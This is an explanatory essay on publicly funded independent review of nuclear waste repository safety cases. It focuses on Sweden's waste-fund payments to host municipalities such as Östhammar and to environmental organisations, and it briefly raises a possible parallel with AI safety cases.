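# Public funding for host communities to hire their own experts on nuclear waste, and whether it could work for AI

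## Who writes and who checks a repository's safety case

Capacity funding is money that lets a body outside a project hire staff or experts to examine it. In nuclear waste policy, the recipients are mostly municipalities, states and environmental organisations, and their experts examine the developer's case that buried waste will not harm the people living above it. Sweden, the United States, Canada, Switzerland and France have all paid for some version of this. Capacity funding may also be useful in AI, where developers have begun to write their own safety cases and people with no technical training may have to judge them.

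A repository is a facility, usually deep underground, for the permanent disposal of nuclear waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international standards, describes geological disposal in its 2011 safety requirements as the use of tunnels, vaults or silos at least a few hundred metres down. If the waste is meant to be retrieved, the IAEA counts it as storage rather than disposal. The main candidates for deep burial are spent reactor fuel and the high-level waste left over from reprocessing it. According to EHN's *Engineers seek community consent for nuclear waste site*, Finland's Onkalo repository lies 1,500 feet (about 450 metres) down, and its copper and cast-iron casks are designed to last 100,000 years.

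Several barriers are designed to overlap between the waste and the surface, including the solid waste itself, the canister, the material packed around it, the tunnel seals and the rock. *Development of a generic safety narrative for a UK geological disposal facility* describes a clay buffer that protects the container and, if the container fails, slows the escape of radioactive material. After closure, the barriers have to work unattended because nobody can promise that later societies will monitor the site. The IAEA does not expect complete containment for all time, which it calls impracticable, and unnecessary because the hazard declines as the waste decays. The argument is therefore about how much radioactive material will escape, when, and whom it will reach.

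### An argument in place of a test

A repository developer has no equivalent of an aircraft maker's prototype flight, because the waste needs isolating for hundreds of thousands of years and experiments in laboratories and underground test tunnels can run only for years or decades. More drilling helps only up to a point because, as the IAEA's 2012 guide to safety cases notes, investigators can never fully characterise a geological barrier without disturbing the properties that make it a good one. Under the United States disposal rule *40 CFR 191.24*, proof of future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", and the developer has to establish a "reasonable expectation" of compliance instead.

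The developer produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the facility is safe enough. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes how developers build one. An early version may rest on generic assumptions about the type of rock. By the time the developer asks for permission to build, the case needs enough facts about the actual site for the authorities to decide. The developer keeps revising it during construction and operation.

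The developer first describes how groundwater moves through the site, what is dissolved in it, how much of each kind of waste the repository will hold, and what each barrier should do and for how long. It then sets out scenarios, which are simplified accounts of how the repository might evolve. The French developer Andra used five in its 2005 case, according to the NEA. In the first, everything works as designed. In the other four, the seals fail, the containers fail early, somebody drills a borehole into the repository, or all the safety functions fail to some extent. For each scenario, modellers calculate heat, water flow, mechanical stress and chemistry, then use the results to estimate how much radioactive material would reach the surface and what dose a person living there would receive.

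The developer then compares that dose with a criterion. The IAEA sets a design constraint of a radiation dose of 0.3 millisieverts a year for natural processes affecting a single disposal facility. The alternative constraint is a risk of fatal cancer or serious hereditary effects of roughly one in 100,000 a year. The IAEA's limit for a member of the public from all planned sources together is 1 millisievert a year.

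These numbers are less certain than they look. The NEA says models "cannot provide exact predictions". Nobody knows where people will live or what they will eat in 50,000 years, so a calculated dose is an indicator of how well the repository performs. The IAEA warns that, far enough into the future, the uncertainties may grow so large that the dose criteria are no longer a reasonable basis for decisions.

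The NEA sorts the uncertainties into three kinds: what will happen to the repository, whether the models describe the processes properly, and whether the values fed into them are right. Developers have five accepted ways of dealing with an uncertainty:

- show that it makes no difference to safety;
- calculate across a range of values;
- assume something deliberately pessimistic;
- rule the event out as too improbable or too mild to matter;
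- adopt a convention, such as a "reference man" who lives as people do today.

Each of these involves a judgement by the developer's own staff, for example that a value was pessimistic enough or an event improbable enough to drop. An outside reader with the right training can ask for the reasons. The NEA wants technical readers to be able to trace every key assumption to its basis, and audiences beyond the regulator to be able to audit the case. The developer ends the case with a statement of confidence, and readers have to decide whether they share it.

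### Implementer, regulator and host

KASAM (2004), the Swedish government's advisory council on nuclear waste, named three main actors in any lasting solution: the reactor licensees, the government and the population of the municipality that takes the facility. In work on a safety case, these correspond to the implementer, the regulator and the host.

The implementer, which the IAEA's requirements call the "operator", is the company or agency that plans, builds and runs the repository. Under those requirements, it investigates the site, commissions the research, carries out the safety assessment and writes the safety case. The party that wants the licence therefore produces most of the evidence for granting it. This is deliberate, because the IAEA places the prime responsibility for safety on the operator. It is also hard to see who else would spend decades studying one site.

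The regulator, a public authority, reviews the safety case and either advises on the licence or decides whether to grant it. The IAEA requires the regulator to keep competent staff and to acquire the means for independent assessment.

The host is the community where the repository would go, usually represented by its municipal council. The IAEA has separate numbered requirements for the duties of the government, the regulator and the operator, but none for the host. It acknowledges that people increasingly see the involvement of "interested parties" as very important, but leaves the details outside the scope of its standard.

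The three parties know very different amounts. An implementer's staff may have worked on the project for their whole careers. Regulators employ specialists, and the NEA suggests that they talk to the implementer early so that they understand the application before it arrives, provided neither side compromises its independence. Councillors have to learn about the subject while also dealing with schools and roads. The safety case published by NUMO, Japan's implementer, is written for experts with some technical understanding of geological disposal, according to the Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *The review of the NUMO safety case*. Implementers also write summaries for other readers, but these mostly give results, and an important assumption may be in a supporting report several levels below the summary.

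The Climate Solutions News commentary *Disposing Of Nuclear Waste Is A Matter Of Civics, Not Science* argues that affected communities have neither the skills nor the people to engage with complex science over decades. This is opinion, and it is probably truer of a remote village than of a town with a nuclear power station and engineers among its voters.

### Waste funds, and money for other purposes

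The nuclear industry usually pays to close this gap. The IAEA holds that the generations that produce the waste have to find and apply a safe solution for it. The polluter-pays principle is the financial side of that idea, and it requires the companies that made the waste to pay for dealing with it. Reactors close long before the last canister goes underground, so several governments collect the money in advance and keep it in a waste fund.

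According to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*, Sweden's reactor owners pay into a fund through a yearly fee on the electricity they supply, between 5.6 and 10.0 öre per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Barsebäck Kraft pays a flat SEK 370 million a year. The owners also pledge collateral against fees they have not yet paid. The fund held SEK 82.9 billion at the end of 2024. Most of the money paid out goes to the companies doing the work. SKB, the Swedish implementer, received about SEK 1.86 billion in 2024, while two host municipalities together received SEK 4.6 million.

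If examining the safety case is part of the cost of disposal, polluters should pay for the host's experts through a waste fund, so that local taxpayers do not have to. The fund also means that a council does not have to ask the implementer for money to criticise its work. This funding is still not fully independent of the industry or the government, because the industry has an interest in low fees and a government can narrow what the fund may pay for.

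Capacity funding is different from compensation and community benefits, though the three are easily confused. Compensation makes up for a burden, such as a fall in house prices. Community benefits reward or develop the place that accepts the facility. The UK government's *Overview of international siting processes* (2013) lists jobs and work for local suppliers as benefits a Canadian host could expect. A town can receive both compensation and benefits and still have nobody who can assess the safety case. A presentation on Swedish practice published by the Municipality of South Bruce in Ontario makes a similar distinction, with municipal review and an "Added Values" agreement with the industry under separate headings.

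Repository jobs and review money also differ in timing. The jobs come only if the repository is built, which gives the council a reason to say yes. Review money is useful only before the council decides, and the council must be able to safely spend it on looking for reasons to say no.

Public information money is closer to funding for a community's own experts. It pays for meetings, brochures, exhibitions and communication training. *Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* (Bailey, Bernier and colleagues, 2017) recommends such training so that technical experts can communicate better and build trust with the local community. Better explanation helps a council understand the implementer's case, but it doesn't give the council anyone whose job is to look for weaknesses in it.

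### A councillor and a canister

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a councillor reads in a summary that corrosion will remove about 1 millimetre of a canister's 50-millimetre copper wall in 100,000 years. She cannot tell whether the estimate is cautious or optimistic.

The council hires a chemist, who finds the assumptions behind the figure in a supporting report. The modellers assumed that sulphide, which corrodes copper, stays at today's average level in the groundwater and reaches the canister only by seeping through intact clay. He asks the implementer for the borehole measurements behind the average and finds that three of the forty are ten times higher. When he reruns the calculation with the high value, the loss rises to 10 millimetres, which the wall can withstand. He then also assumes that flowing water has washed the clay away from some canisters, so that sulphide reaches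 them another ten times faster. Those canisters lose a millimetre of copper every thousand years, and their walls are gone after 50,000 years.

The councillor can now ask in a public meeting how many canisters could lose their clay, and whether the dose calculation includes them. Before, she could only choose whether to believe the summary. The repository may still be safe, since a handful of failed canisters might cause only a trivial dose, and the implementer may have good grounds for expecting the clay to stay in place.

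### Does a council need its own experts?

The main argument for capacity funding is that a council that has to approve or refuse a repository needs advice it trusts, and the people who offer free advice tend to want a particular answer. Jacob Spangenberg, mayor of a Swedish host municipality, made this complaint about both the industry and its opponents in KUNC's *In Sweden, a Tempered Approach to Nuclear Waste* (2011). Support for the funding also comes from groups that hope it will lead to rather different outcomes. In *Consent Based Siting and Success Stories* (2025), the campaign group Beyond Nuclear wants candidate hosts to have the information and resources for informed participation before siting and licensing decisions. Nuclear experts on a conference panel covered in Exchange Monitor's *In Siting Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2021) thought that working with would-be opponents helps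 to get repositories built, and one of them spoke in support of "informed critics".

European researchers have made a related case. COWAM (2003), a project on local decisions about nuclear waste, included non-experts' access to expertise as a heading in its recommendations. *Contribution local communities to safety*, from the later project COWAM in Practice, drew on findings that safety depends partly on how well people watch over a site, and that local communities carry that task from one generation to the next. This argument is weaker for a deep repository after closure, because the design is supposed to stay safe with nobody watching. It is stronger for the decades of operation before closure and for waste buried near the surface.

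The main argument against funding a community's own experts is duplication. A competent regulator already reviews the safety case, with more staff, time and legal powers than any council could obtain. SKB's *The review process* lists who examined its application for a spent-fuel repository: the authorities' own experts, a court, an international panel appointed by the Nuclear Energy Agency, universities, municipalities and environmental organisations. The regulator took nearly seven years. Three consultants on a municipal contract will not redo that work, and a fee-payer might reasonably object to paying them to try. But the municipalities and environmental organisations on that list can contribute little on a technical question unless somebody pays for their experts.

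A second review is wasted if it finds nothing the first one missed. SKB's application is a mixed example, because the court's review led to more evidence but did not change the result. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority endorsed the application on 23 January 2018, according to its *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel*. The same day the court, which had heard the regulator's specialists in person, made its approval conditional on more documentation about how long the copper canisters would last. So two competent bodies disagreed about whether the evidence on a central barrier was enough. SKB supplied more, the regulator found that it strengthened its earlier view, and the government granted the licence in January 2022.

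A regulator checks whether the safety case meets the regulations. Some uncertainty remains even when it does, so a council also has to consider whether its own town should accept that uncertainty. No regulator has a duty to settle that question for the council.

Lay councillors face a harder problem when their expert and the regulator's disagree. They cannot judge the chemistry themselves, and their consultant is not fully neutral. The IAEA defines independent peer reviewers as people with no direct financial or political interest in the outcome, and a consultant may meet that test personally while working for a council that does not. The IAEA's peer review rules also call for a written record of the reviewers' comments, the operator's responses and the reviewers' evaluation of those responses. A council could insist on the same record, which would show councillors which questions had gone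 unanswered even if they could not follow every equation.

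## Sweden: waste-fund money for host municipalities

Two Swedish municipalities can charge the waste fund for part of their work on nuclear waste. Östhammar, on the coast north of Stockholm, includes Forsmark, where a repository for short-lived waste opened in 1988 and where SKB plans to bury the country's spent reactor fuel. Oskarshamn, further south, has the interim store for that fuel and is due to get the plant that will seal it into canisters. The Financing Act, which governs the waste fund, lists the kinds of work a municipality may claim for, and most disputes have been about that list.

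### Two permits and one veto

A Swedish repository needs permits under two laws, which the government explained in *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023), the bill that last changed the funding rules. Under the Environmental Code, a land and environment court prepares the case and the government decides whether to allow the project. This review covers the choice of site, land use, transport and environmental effects. Safety falls mainly under the Nuclear Activities Act, for which the Radiation Safety Authority prepares the case and the government again decides.

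Municipalities have a veto only under the Environmental Code, which generally requires the municipal council's approval before the government may allow a nuclear facility. Under the Nuclear Activities Act, the council can comment on the application but cannot stop it.

Östhammar had about 25 years to prepare for its vote. SKB asked in 1995 for permission to study the area, and it investigated only in municipalities that agreed. It chose Forsmark in 2009 and applied for permission to build in 2011. According to Östhammar municipality, the council took its veto decisions in 2020 and 2021 and accepted both the spent-fuel repository and an expansion of the repository for short-lived waste. The government allowed the expansion in December 2021 and the spent-fuel repository on 27 January 2022, which ended the council's formal role in approving them.

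Much of the detailed safety evidence comes after this point. The government licensed the spent-fuel repository on the basis of a broad, conceptual description. It then required a stepwise review, in which SKB must get the regulator's approval for a safety report before construction, another before trial operation and a third before routine operation, which SKB expects to reach around 2038. Each report has to be more detailed than the last, and the regulator will also examine whether the licensed technical solutions work in practice.

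No law gives the municipality a defined role in the stepwise review, and by the time SKB has to show the details, the council has already decided whether to use its veto. The regulator said it intended to cooperate with Östhammar so that the municipality could follow the work. But the government decided that the licence didn't need a condition on this, according to *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), a memorandum from Miljödepartementet, the environment ministry.

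### What the law covered before 2024

The municipalities gained a legal right to waste-fund money in 1996, soon after SKB had begun looking for a site. The law covered only the cost of informing the public about spent fuel and nuclear waste. Because officials have to study a subject before they can explain it, the government said at the time that the fund would also pay for following and assessing repository questions. It would pay for this work only as far as it was necessary for informing the public, a condition that was central to later disputes.

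In 2017 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, extended the right to waste-fund money to cover the council's own examination of a repository application. The government had argued that the council's veto obliged it to take an active part, and that it was illogical for the industry to pay for the state's share of the examination but not the municipality's.

The new right was tied closely to the veto. It covered the council's examination under the Environmental Code, and only after SKB had applied. It did not cover comments on the same repository under the Nuclear Activities Act, because the council was not a deciding authority there. The fund would therefore pay for work that helped councillors reach their own decision, but not for comments to the regulator about the safety case.

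The extension also came about six years after SKB applied in March 2011. Until then, councillors could use the fund only for the part of their preparation that counted as informing the public. The government's approval of the spent-fuel repository in January 2022 ended the council's role as a deciding authority on that project, and with it the wider right to payment, which had lasted about four years.

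That summer, Sweden's environment ministry (Miljödepartementet) said that Östhammar and Oskarshamn could claim money for following the two projects to the extent that the public needed information about them. They could not claim for taking part in the proceedings, for example by submitting written comments. The council thus lost its funding for contributing to the stepwise review just as the review was about to begin.

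### Who applies and who decides

Only a municipality where a repository is planned or under construction may apply. It applies once a year, by the end of September, for money for the following calendar year. The National Debt Office decides how much to grant and what the municipality may use it for. The fund pays in advance, and the Debt Office then audits the spending. A municipality can appeal a decision to the government.

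The maximum is SEK 10 million for each municipality each year. The government set this maximum in an ordinance, so it can change the amount without the Riksdag's approval. But the list of permitted purposes is in the act itself. Environmental organisations suggested moving the details to the ordinance to simplify the law, but the government refused, partly because a right written into the act gives municipalities more security.

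The ceiling has probably mattered less than the list of permitted uses, since a higher ceiling doesn't help a municipality if the law doesn't cover the work it wants to do. The two municipalities shared SEK 4.6 million in 2024, less than a quarter of what the ceiling would have allowed. The Debt Office granted Östhammar's application for that year in full, according to a report to the council, Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2024-02-13* (2024). Payments vary a lot from year to year, so 2024 may have been unusually low.

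The Debt Office (Riksgälden) has found even these small claims awkward to handle. *Remissyttrande avseende promemorian* (2022), its comments on the ministry's memorandum, describes difficulty in making sure that municipalities spent the money on the right things and in getting enough documentation from them. Applications and accounts went back and forth many times and took disproportionately long for very small sums. If the ministry's proposals became law, the office expected to need about one extra full-time post, also paid for by the waste fund. That estimate included work on grants to environmental organisations.

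Some of this is necessary, because reactor owners pay the fees for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect somebody to check how the money is spent. But if it takes an additional official to supervise a few million kronor, the rules are probably too hard to apply.

The Debt Office also wanted the regulator to send it information about the stepwise review to help it judge claims. This was practical, since the Debt Office employs financial analysts and the regulator knows what each stage involves. But the arrangement would also give the regulator some indirect influence over who gets paid to comment on its work. The government, too, both licenses the repository and rules on appeals about the money. So although the money doesn't come through SKB, Östhammar depends on public bodies that have their own roles in the project.

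### The research programme Östhammar did not review

A dispute about research shows the effect of the old rules most clearly. Every three years, the reactor owners have to submit the Fud programme, which sets out the research and development they still need to do on subjects such as the canister, the rock and conditions inside the repository. The regulator asks municipalities and other bodies for comments, then sends the programme to the government with its own opinion.

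Östhammar asked for waste-fund money to review the programme. The Debt Office refused, and Östhammar lost its appeal to the government. When the regulator invited comments on the 2019 programme, the municipality declined and cited the refusal as its reason.

This was one of several refusals. On 11 April 2019 the government rejected an appeal about Östhammar's money for that year, and on 1 July 2021 it rejected another about the money for 2021. According to Miljödepartementet's summary, the rejected claims included reviewing the research programme, preparing comments for the regulator, preserving information for future generations and taking part in international work. The government's reason for rejecting all of them was that the law did not allow the fee to pay for such costs. Östhammar learned the outcome for 2021 halfway through the year, and decisions that late make it hard to plan hiring.

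Östhammar could still have commented after the refusal, either by paying for the review out of local taxes or by sending in a shorter comment. Its silence may have been partly a protest, since in November 2019 it joined Oskarshamn in petitioning the government to change the law. The refusal was consistent with the law, but the regulator still lost the views of the municipality that would host the repository. The government later conceded much of the point when it argued that municipal comments could add a local perspective to the research and help examine it from all sides.

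### Learning to inform and learning to comment

In their 2019 petition, the two municipalities asked for the fund to cover all their repository work, from site selection to final closure. They argued that the examinations under the two laws were closely linked, so they had to understand both to know how the project would affect their residents. This took specialist knowledge that a municipality doesn't normally need. Worried residents also tended to go to the municipality first. The municipalities thought it unfair for two local authorities to bear the costs of a national problem.

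Under the old rules, the fund paid an official to study a subject in order to inform the public, but not to prepare a formal comment. When the ministry proposed a more limited change in 2022, the municipalities objected that it would be hard to tell learning for one purpose from learning for another.

Suppose an official spends four days reading SKB's reports on canister corrosion and a fifth day writing about them. If she writes an article for the municipal newsletter, the fund can pay for all five days. If she writes to the regulator instead, the fund can't pay for the letter, and whether it can pay for the reading depends on why she did it. If she writes both, somebody has to divide the four days of reading between the article and the letter, even though she used the same reading for both.

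More paperwork from the municipality could not have resolved the Debt Office's complaint, because the office was trying to establish the purpose of work that often had more than one. The rule also gave the municipality an odd incentive, since an official who found a weakness in SKB's reasoning could charge the fund for telling residents about it but not for telling the regulator, who could act on it.

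The government did not think the overlap between the two laws justified paying for municipal comments under both. It said the next repository, for long-lived low- and intermediate-level waste, was not expected to be a more complex case than the spent-fuel one. Municipalities had received no money for commenting on the spent-fuel application under the Nuclear Activities Act, so the government saw no reason to start paying now. This argument is weak because it uses the earlier exclusion to justify the later one. It also doesn't address the complaint that officials cannot keep the two kinds of work apart.

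### The extension of 2024

The government did give way on much of what would happen at Forsmark after 2022. Its bill, number 2023/24:41, added three kinds of municipal work to the act:

- following the stepwise review and commenting on the safety reports;
- reviewing and commenting on the three-yearly research programme;
- taking part in the yearly meetings at which SKB has to discuss local environmental matters with the municipalities.

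To prepare for the yearly meetings, the municipalities also have to follow the environmental permit case, and the fund may pay for that too.

The government mainly argued that the stepwise review would deal with safety questions of immediate importance to local people. Municipalities' work on these questions would go beyond what they normally handle and what they need to know to inform the public, so the government counted it as a cost of disposal under the polluter-pays principle. It warned that municipalities might otherwise stay out of the process for lack of money. It also expected thorough scrutiny to reduce the risk that the state would one day have to pay the industry's costs.

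On 2 May 2024, in its report *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar*, the Riksdag's defence committee (Försvarsutskottet) recommended adopting the bill. Nobody had moved to reject it, so the chamber was almost certain to pass it. The Social Democrats and the Centre Party wanted to go further and fund every stage of the examination, repeating the municipalities' point about learning to inform and learning to comment. Under the bill, the new rules would take effect on 1 July 2024, in time for the September applications, and would first apply to costs for 2025.

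The fund still doesn't pay for a municipality to comment on a licence application under the Nuclear Activities Act, to join consultations before SKB applies for an environmental permit, or to take part in the court case that follows the government's approval. The government regarded these as ordinary environmental work for a municipality. It also worried that, if the fund paid one party in a court case, the industry would be covering its opponent's legal costs with no similar right in return. That concern is fair for a trial but weaker for the consultations held beforehand.

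The government also refused to pay for extra work on preserving information for future generations, because nobody had yet settled who would do what. The regulator, however, thought municipalities had an important role in passing on knowledge locally and should receive money for it. A municipality may not pass fund money to local environmental groups, and it can use the money for international work only as part of informing the public.

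These exclusions will matter most to the next host. SKB has not yet chosen a site or a method for the long-lived waste. A municipality that SKB is considering could use the fund to inform its residents once a repository is planned there, and to help the council examine SKB's application. It would have to use its own money to take part in the formal consultations before SKB applies, when the plans are presumably easiest to change. Östhammar has worked on repository questions for three decades, but a new host might have nobody on its staff who has read a safety case.

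The money for the stepwise review stops when the regulator approves the last safety report before routine operation, about ten years into a project that should take about 70. Oskarshamn's county administrative board and the government's advisory council on nuclear waste wanted support to last longer. The government replied that the municipalities would still have money for public information and the research programme, and that local safety boards would help keep the public informed.

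Local safety boards, set up by law near nuclear sites, gather safety information and pass it on to the public. Lokala säkerhetsnämnden's *Protokoll* (2026) records the Oskarshamn board's meeting on 30 April 2026. Seven local politicians spent about two hours hearing from the reactor company, SKB and the county administrative board. They asked how old some faulty reactor valves were and whether SKB had noticed any public curiosity about its coming work in Oskarshamn. The regulator's item was dropped from the agenda. After each presentation, the board decided to note the information. One meeting is little evidence, but a board that works like this cannot replace someone with the time and training to go through a safety report.

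### SKB's objection to municipal reviewers

SKB supported paying the municipalities for the purposes in the ministry's memorandum but objected to the idea that they might review safety reports. SKB and Sydkraft Nuclear Power said such reviews require technical knowledge, and questioned whether anyone except the regulator should have the right to carry them out within the stepwise review.

The Swedish government gave no direct answer. In the bill, it suggested that a municipality could follow and assess the stepwise review, examine parts of the safety reports from a local perspective and submit comments. The ministry had made almost the same suggestion in 2022. The government added in the bill that municipalities would have to respect the need to keep some of the contents secret. It argued that local people have a direct interest in the outcome and that the municipality can raise local safety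 questions. It did not claim that a municipality could match the regulator's expertise, and it gave the municipality no power to approve or reject a report.

SKB has a point if the reviewers are councillors and ordinary municipal staff, but its argument is weaker if the municipality can hire specialists. Competent readers can also disagree with an expert regulator, as the court's doubts about the copper canisters showed.

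The phrase "from a local perspective" doesn't specify which issues count as local. Blasting noise and lorry traffic clearly do, but corrosion of the copper canister is less clear. The sulphide that attacks copper is in the groundwater beneath the municipality, so a council could call corrosion a local safety question, and the fund could then pay for an independent chemist. A cautious official at the Debt Office could reply that copper chemistry is a general scientific matter and belongs to the regulator. In that case, Östhammar could charge the fund for comments on lorry traffic but not for a chemist, and would have to trust others' assessment of the canister.

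The act itself doesn't contain the phrase. It covers municipal work in connection with the examination of safety reports, so a municipality has some room to argue for the wider reading. The Debt Office would decide, or the government on appeal.

### What the money supports in Östhammar

Östhammar created an organisation for repository questions in 1995, a year before municipalities gained a legal right to payment. Its membership has changed as the project has progressed, but it has always combined local politicians and municipal officials. It reviews documents, advises the municipal board and talks with the public. Östhammar applies to the fund each year for this work, so the money helps maintain a standing group that knows the project well. The group is not a panel of outside scientists, but it is better placed than an ordinary council to know which experts to hire and what to ask them.

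Much of the municipality's visible work is public information. By early 2024 it had a repository website, a newsletter and a podcast called *Bergrummet* ("the rock cavern"), and it webcast the meetings of its reference group. That year the organisation also made a small travelling exhibition, which the municipality has shown in its libraries. This focus is roughly what one would expect, because for nearly 30 years informing the public was the safest ground for claiming money from the waste fund.

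The organisation's other job is to help the municipality respond to official consultations. In autumn 2023, for example, Östhammar sent comments to the court considering SKB's environmental permit. Under the rules at the time, the fund could pay the municipality to follow the case so that it could inform residents, but not to write the comments.

Östhammar keeps this work separate from its work on the benefits it expects as a host. In February 2026, a committee of the municipal board had separate activity reports on its agenda for the repository organisation and for "added value" work (minutes, Östhammars kommun, 2026). This separation is useful because residents may trust a review less if it comes from the office responsible for attracting investment.

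In 2026, Oskarshamn received SEK 4.35 million from the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency for its local nuclear power programme, which includes planning a site for new reactors and studying how they would affect the community. This grant is separate from waste-fund money, though the two are easy to confuse. The amount is close to what the waste fund paid both municipalities together in 2024, but none of it is for examining the repository.

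### The first years under the new rules

The extension has not ended the disputes over individual claims. On 8 December 2025 the Debt Office granted most of what Östhammar had requested for its repository organisation in 2026, but refused money for a cultural initiative and a book project. The municipality appealed to the government. This dispute is milder than the earlier ones, which concerned comments on the repository itself, and it is easier to see why a fee-payer might object to funding a book. The municipality might answer that books and culture are good ways to inform people about a repository that will last for thousands of generations.

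Meanwhile, the regulator has continued to ask for Östhammar's views. SKB had to submit its next research programme by 30 September 2025, and the regulator sought comments from about 50 bodies, including Östhammars kommun, before reporting to the government. By then the fund could pay for the work, so lack of money was no longer a reason not to comment.

In February 2026 the regulator asked the municipality to comment by 1 April on proposed conditions for the spent-fuel repository. The conditions concerned programmes that SKB would have to maintain, according to Östhammars kommun's *Svar på remiss gällande villkor om program m.m. för Kärnbränsleförvaret* (2026). The fund pays for comments connected with the review of safety reports. Comments on a proposed condition about programmes are close to that, but an official who read the act strictly might treat them as something else, so the new categories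 also leave some cases unclear.

The same may be true of SKB's plans for the rock it will dig out. In December 2025 SKB applied for an environmental permit to store additional rock at Forsmark, and the municipal board dealt with the municipality's comments on 26 May 2026. By the government's reasoning in the bill, commenting on such an application is ordinary environmental work, which the municipality should pay for itself. Yet Östhammar has to consider the rock only because it comes out of the repositories.

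SKB began the underground expansion of its repository for short-lived waste first. By April 2026 it had excavated about 1.8 kilometres of access tunnel and reached the planned depth of 140 metres, and it expected to finish in 2030. It had submitted the safety report for that work in April 2023, while the old rules still applied.

The spent-fuel repository is at an earlier stage. The court granted its environmental permit in October 2024, and SKB applied for the next approval in January 2025. In April 2026 the regulator was still reviewing the safety report. SKB was preparing the ground at Forsmark and hoped to start blasting underground in 2027. The safety report appears to be the first that Östhammar can comment on at the fund's expense from the start of the regulator's review.

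## Sweden: money for environmental organisations

From 2005 to 2017 the waste fund also paid for work by Swedish environmental organisations. They have no veto over a repository and, unlike a council, they do not answer to the people who will live beside it. The government paid them because it thought they would ask SKB better questions if they could afford their own experts. Their funding later came from yearly grants in the state budget, and in 2023 the government declined to make them eligible for the waste fund again.

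Two coalitions were receiving support in 2022, according to Miljödepartementet, the environment ministry. Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning, or MKG, consists of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, three of its county branches, Friends of the Earth Sweden and the youth organisation Fältbiologerna. Milkas combines a national campaign against nuclear power and nuclear weapons with a federation of energy associations. If the waste fund supports groups like these, reactor owners are paying people who want the reactors closed, which probably explains some of the industry's resistance.

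### Small sums through the municipalities

When municipalities gained their own right to money from the fund in 1996, the government said it did not intend organisations to receive any for informing people about nuclear waste. Municipalities still began passing small amounts to local associations and opinion groups, and the government at first accepted this.

One recipient was Oss, a group in Östhammar that campaigns for safe disposal. From 2004 it received money from the fund through the municipality, usually applying for between SEK 200,000 and 450,000. It spent most of this on public information, including an information officer's wages, because it could only spend the money on things the municipality could claim for. Oss was the group closest to the planned repository, but it had little or nothing to pay a chemist to check SKB's calculations.

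### The trial of 2004

A four-year trial starting on 1 August 2004 gave national organisations their own access to the fund. An official inquiry, Finansieringsutredningen (2003), had already considered the reasons for and against such support and how to evaluate it.

The government argued that disposing of spent fuel was unlike any other issue and that the eventual decisions needed very broad acceptance. It said national associations therefore had to be able to take part in SKB's consultations and hire experts they needed and trusted. The government hoped the associations' well-founded questions would improve SKB's environmental impact statement. This was a fairly modest aim, since the associations would not decide anything and SKB would still write the documents.

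SKB, backed by the rest of the nuclear industry, opposed the trial. *Ideella föreningars möjlighet att långsiktigt medverka i processen som rör slutförvaring* (2019), a letter from Kärnavfallsrådet, the government's advisory council on nuclear waste, describes the objections. SKB feared that the support would blur the parties' responsibilities and distort their influence in the consultations. It also noted that the Environmental Code did not require developers to pay for organisations to take part. It proposed instead giving the municipalities where it was investigating sites more scope to support the various participants.

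SKB's alternative would have kept the money local, but critics would have depended on a council that might want the repository. Oss's experience shows another drawback, because the limits on what a municipality could claim also determined what the group could do.

### Who could apply, and for what

To qualify for funding, an association needed at least 1,000 members, though several could apply together and combine their membership numbers. The Environmental Code lets an association with 100 members appeal against a permit, so a local group with a few hundred members could challenge SKB in court without qualifying on its own for money to prepare its case. An association also needed a democratically chosen board, a yearly meeting open to members and written statutes. Business could not be its main source of income, and it had to take part in the statutory consultations on the repository.

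One association could receive up to SEK 2.5 million a year, and all associations together could receive up to SEK 3.5 million. A large coalition could therefore receive more than two-thirds of the money. If acceptable claims exceeded the total, the National Debt Office had to divide it, taking into account geographical spread, membership, need and earlier support. Each host municipality, by contrast, could apply for up to SEK 10 million.

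The money covered wages, premises and administration for three kinds of work:

- taking part in the consultations;
- commenting on the licence application and the environmental impact statement;
- following and assessing how disposal of spent fuel might affect people's health and the environment.

Associations could not use it for information aimed directly at the public, except as part of the consultations.

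For most of the period, the fund paid municipalities to inform residents but not to comment on SKB's work, while it paid environmental organisations to comment on that work but not to inform the wider public.

The third category could cover more than the consultations. In March 2008, Naturskyddsföreningen and MKG commented jointly on SKB's 2007 research programme in *Naturskyddsföreningens och Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgransknings, MKG:s, yttrande*. The fund probably paid for some of the staff time spent on these comments. Eleven years later, Östhammar could not get fund money for the same kind of review.

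Two official bodies also reviewed the 2007 programme. SKI, the nuclear regulator at the time, sent the government its *Review Statement and Evaluation* (2008), and the advisory council, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, published its assessment in English as *Final Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (2009). The government's reason for using fees to fund a third review was that the organisations would bring experts of their own choosing, whom their members might believe when they did not believe the regulator.

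### May waste fees pay for associations?

The Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that examines bills before they go to parliament, recommended removing the support from the bill that became the present Financing Act of 2006. The act's purpose was to make the industry pay for dealing with its waste, and the Council doubted that helping associations served that purpose. It said the state normally supports associations out of taxes, not out of fees meant for specific costs of an industrial or commercial activity.

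It is unclear how closely the Council had looked at the question before the trial. Kärnavfallsrådet states that the Council raised no objection in 2004. Miljödepartementet states that the government did not give the Council a chance to comment on that change. Both statements could be true if the Council examined other parts of the same bill.

The government kept the provision and gave two reasons. The Nuclear Activities Act already required reactor owners to carry out comprehensive research and development, and the government interpreted this as including examining disposal from all sides. It also thought the payments fitted the Environmental Code's rules on impact assessment, because the applicant has to pay for the impact statement and consultation is part of preparing it.

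The second reason seems stronger to me than the first only if "consultation" is taken seriously as evidence-gathering.

An association that asks a good question while SKB is still preparing the document helps improve it. That argument no longer applies once the consultations are over and the parties meet in court, which later caused trouble.

### The 2008 evaluation

In 2008 the government asked Statskontoret, the Swedish Agency for Public Management, to evaluate whether the associations had used the trial money as intended, what effect it had had and whether the funding should continue. Miljödepartementet summarises the resulting report, number 2008:5.

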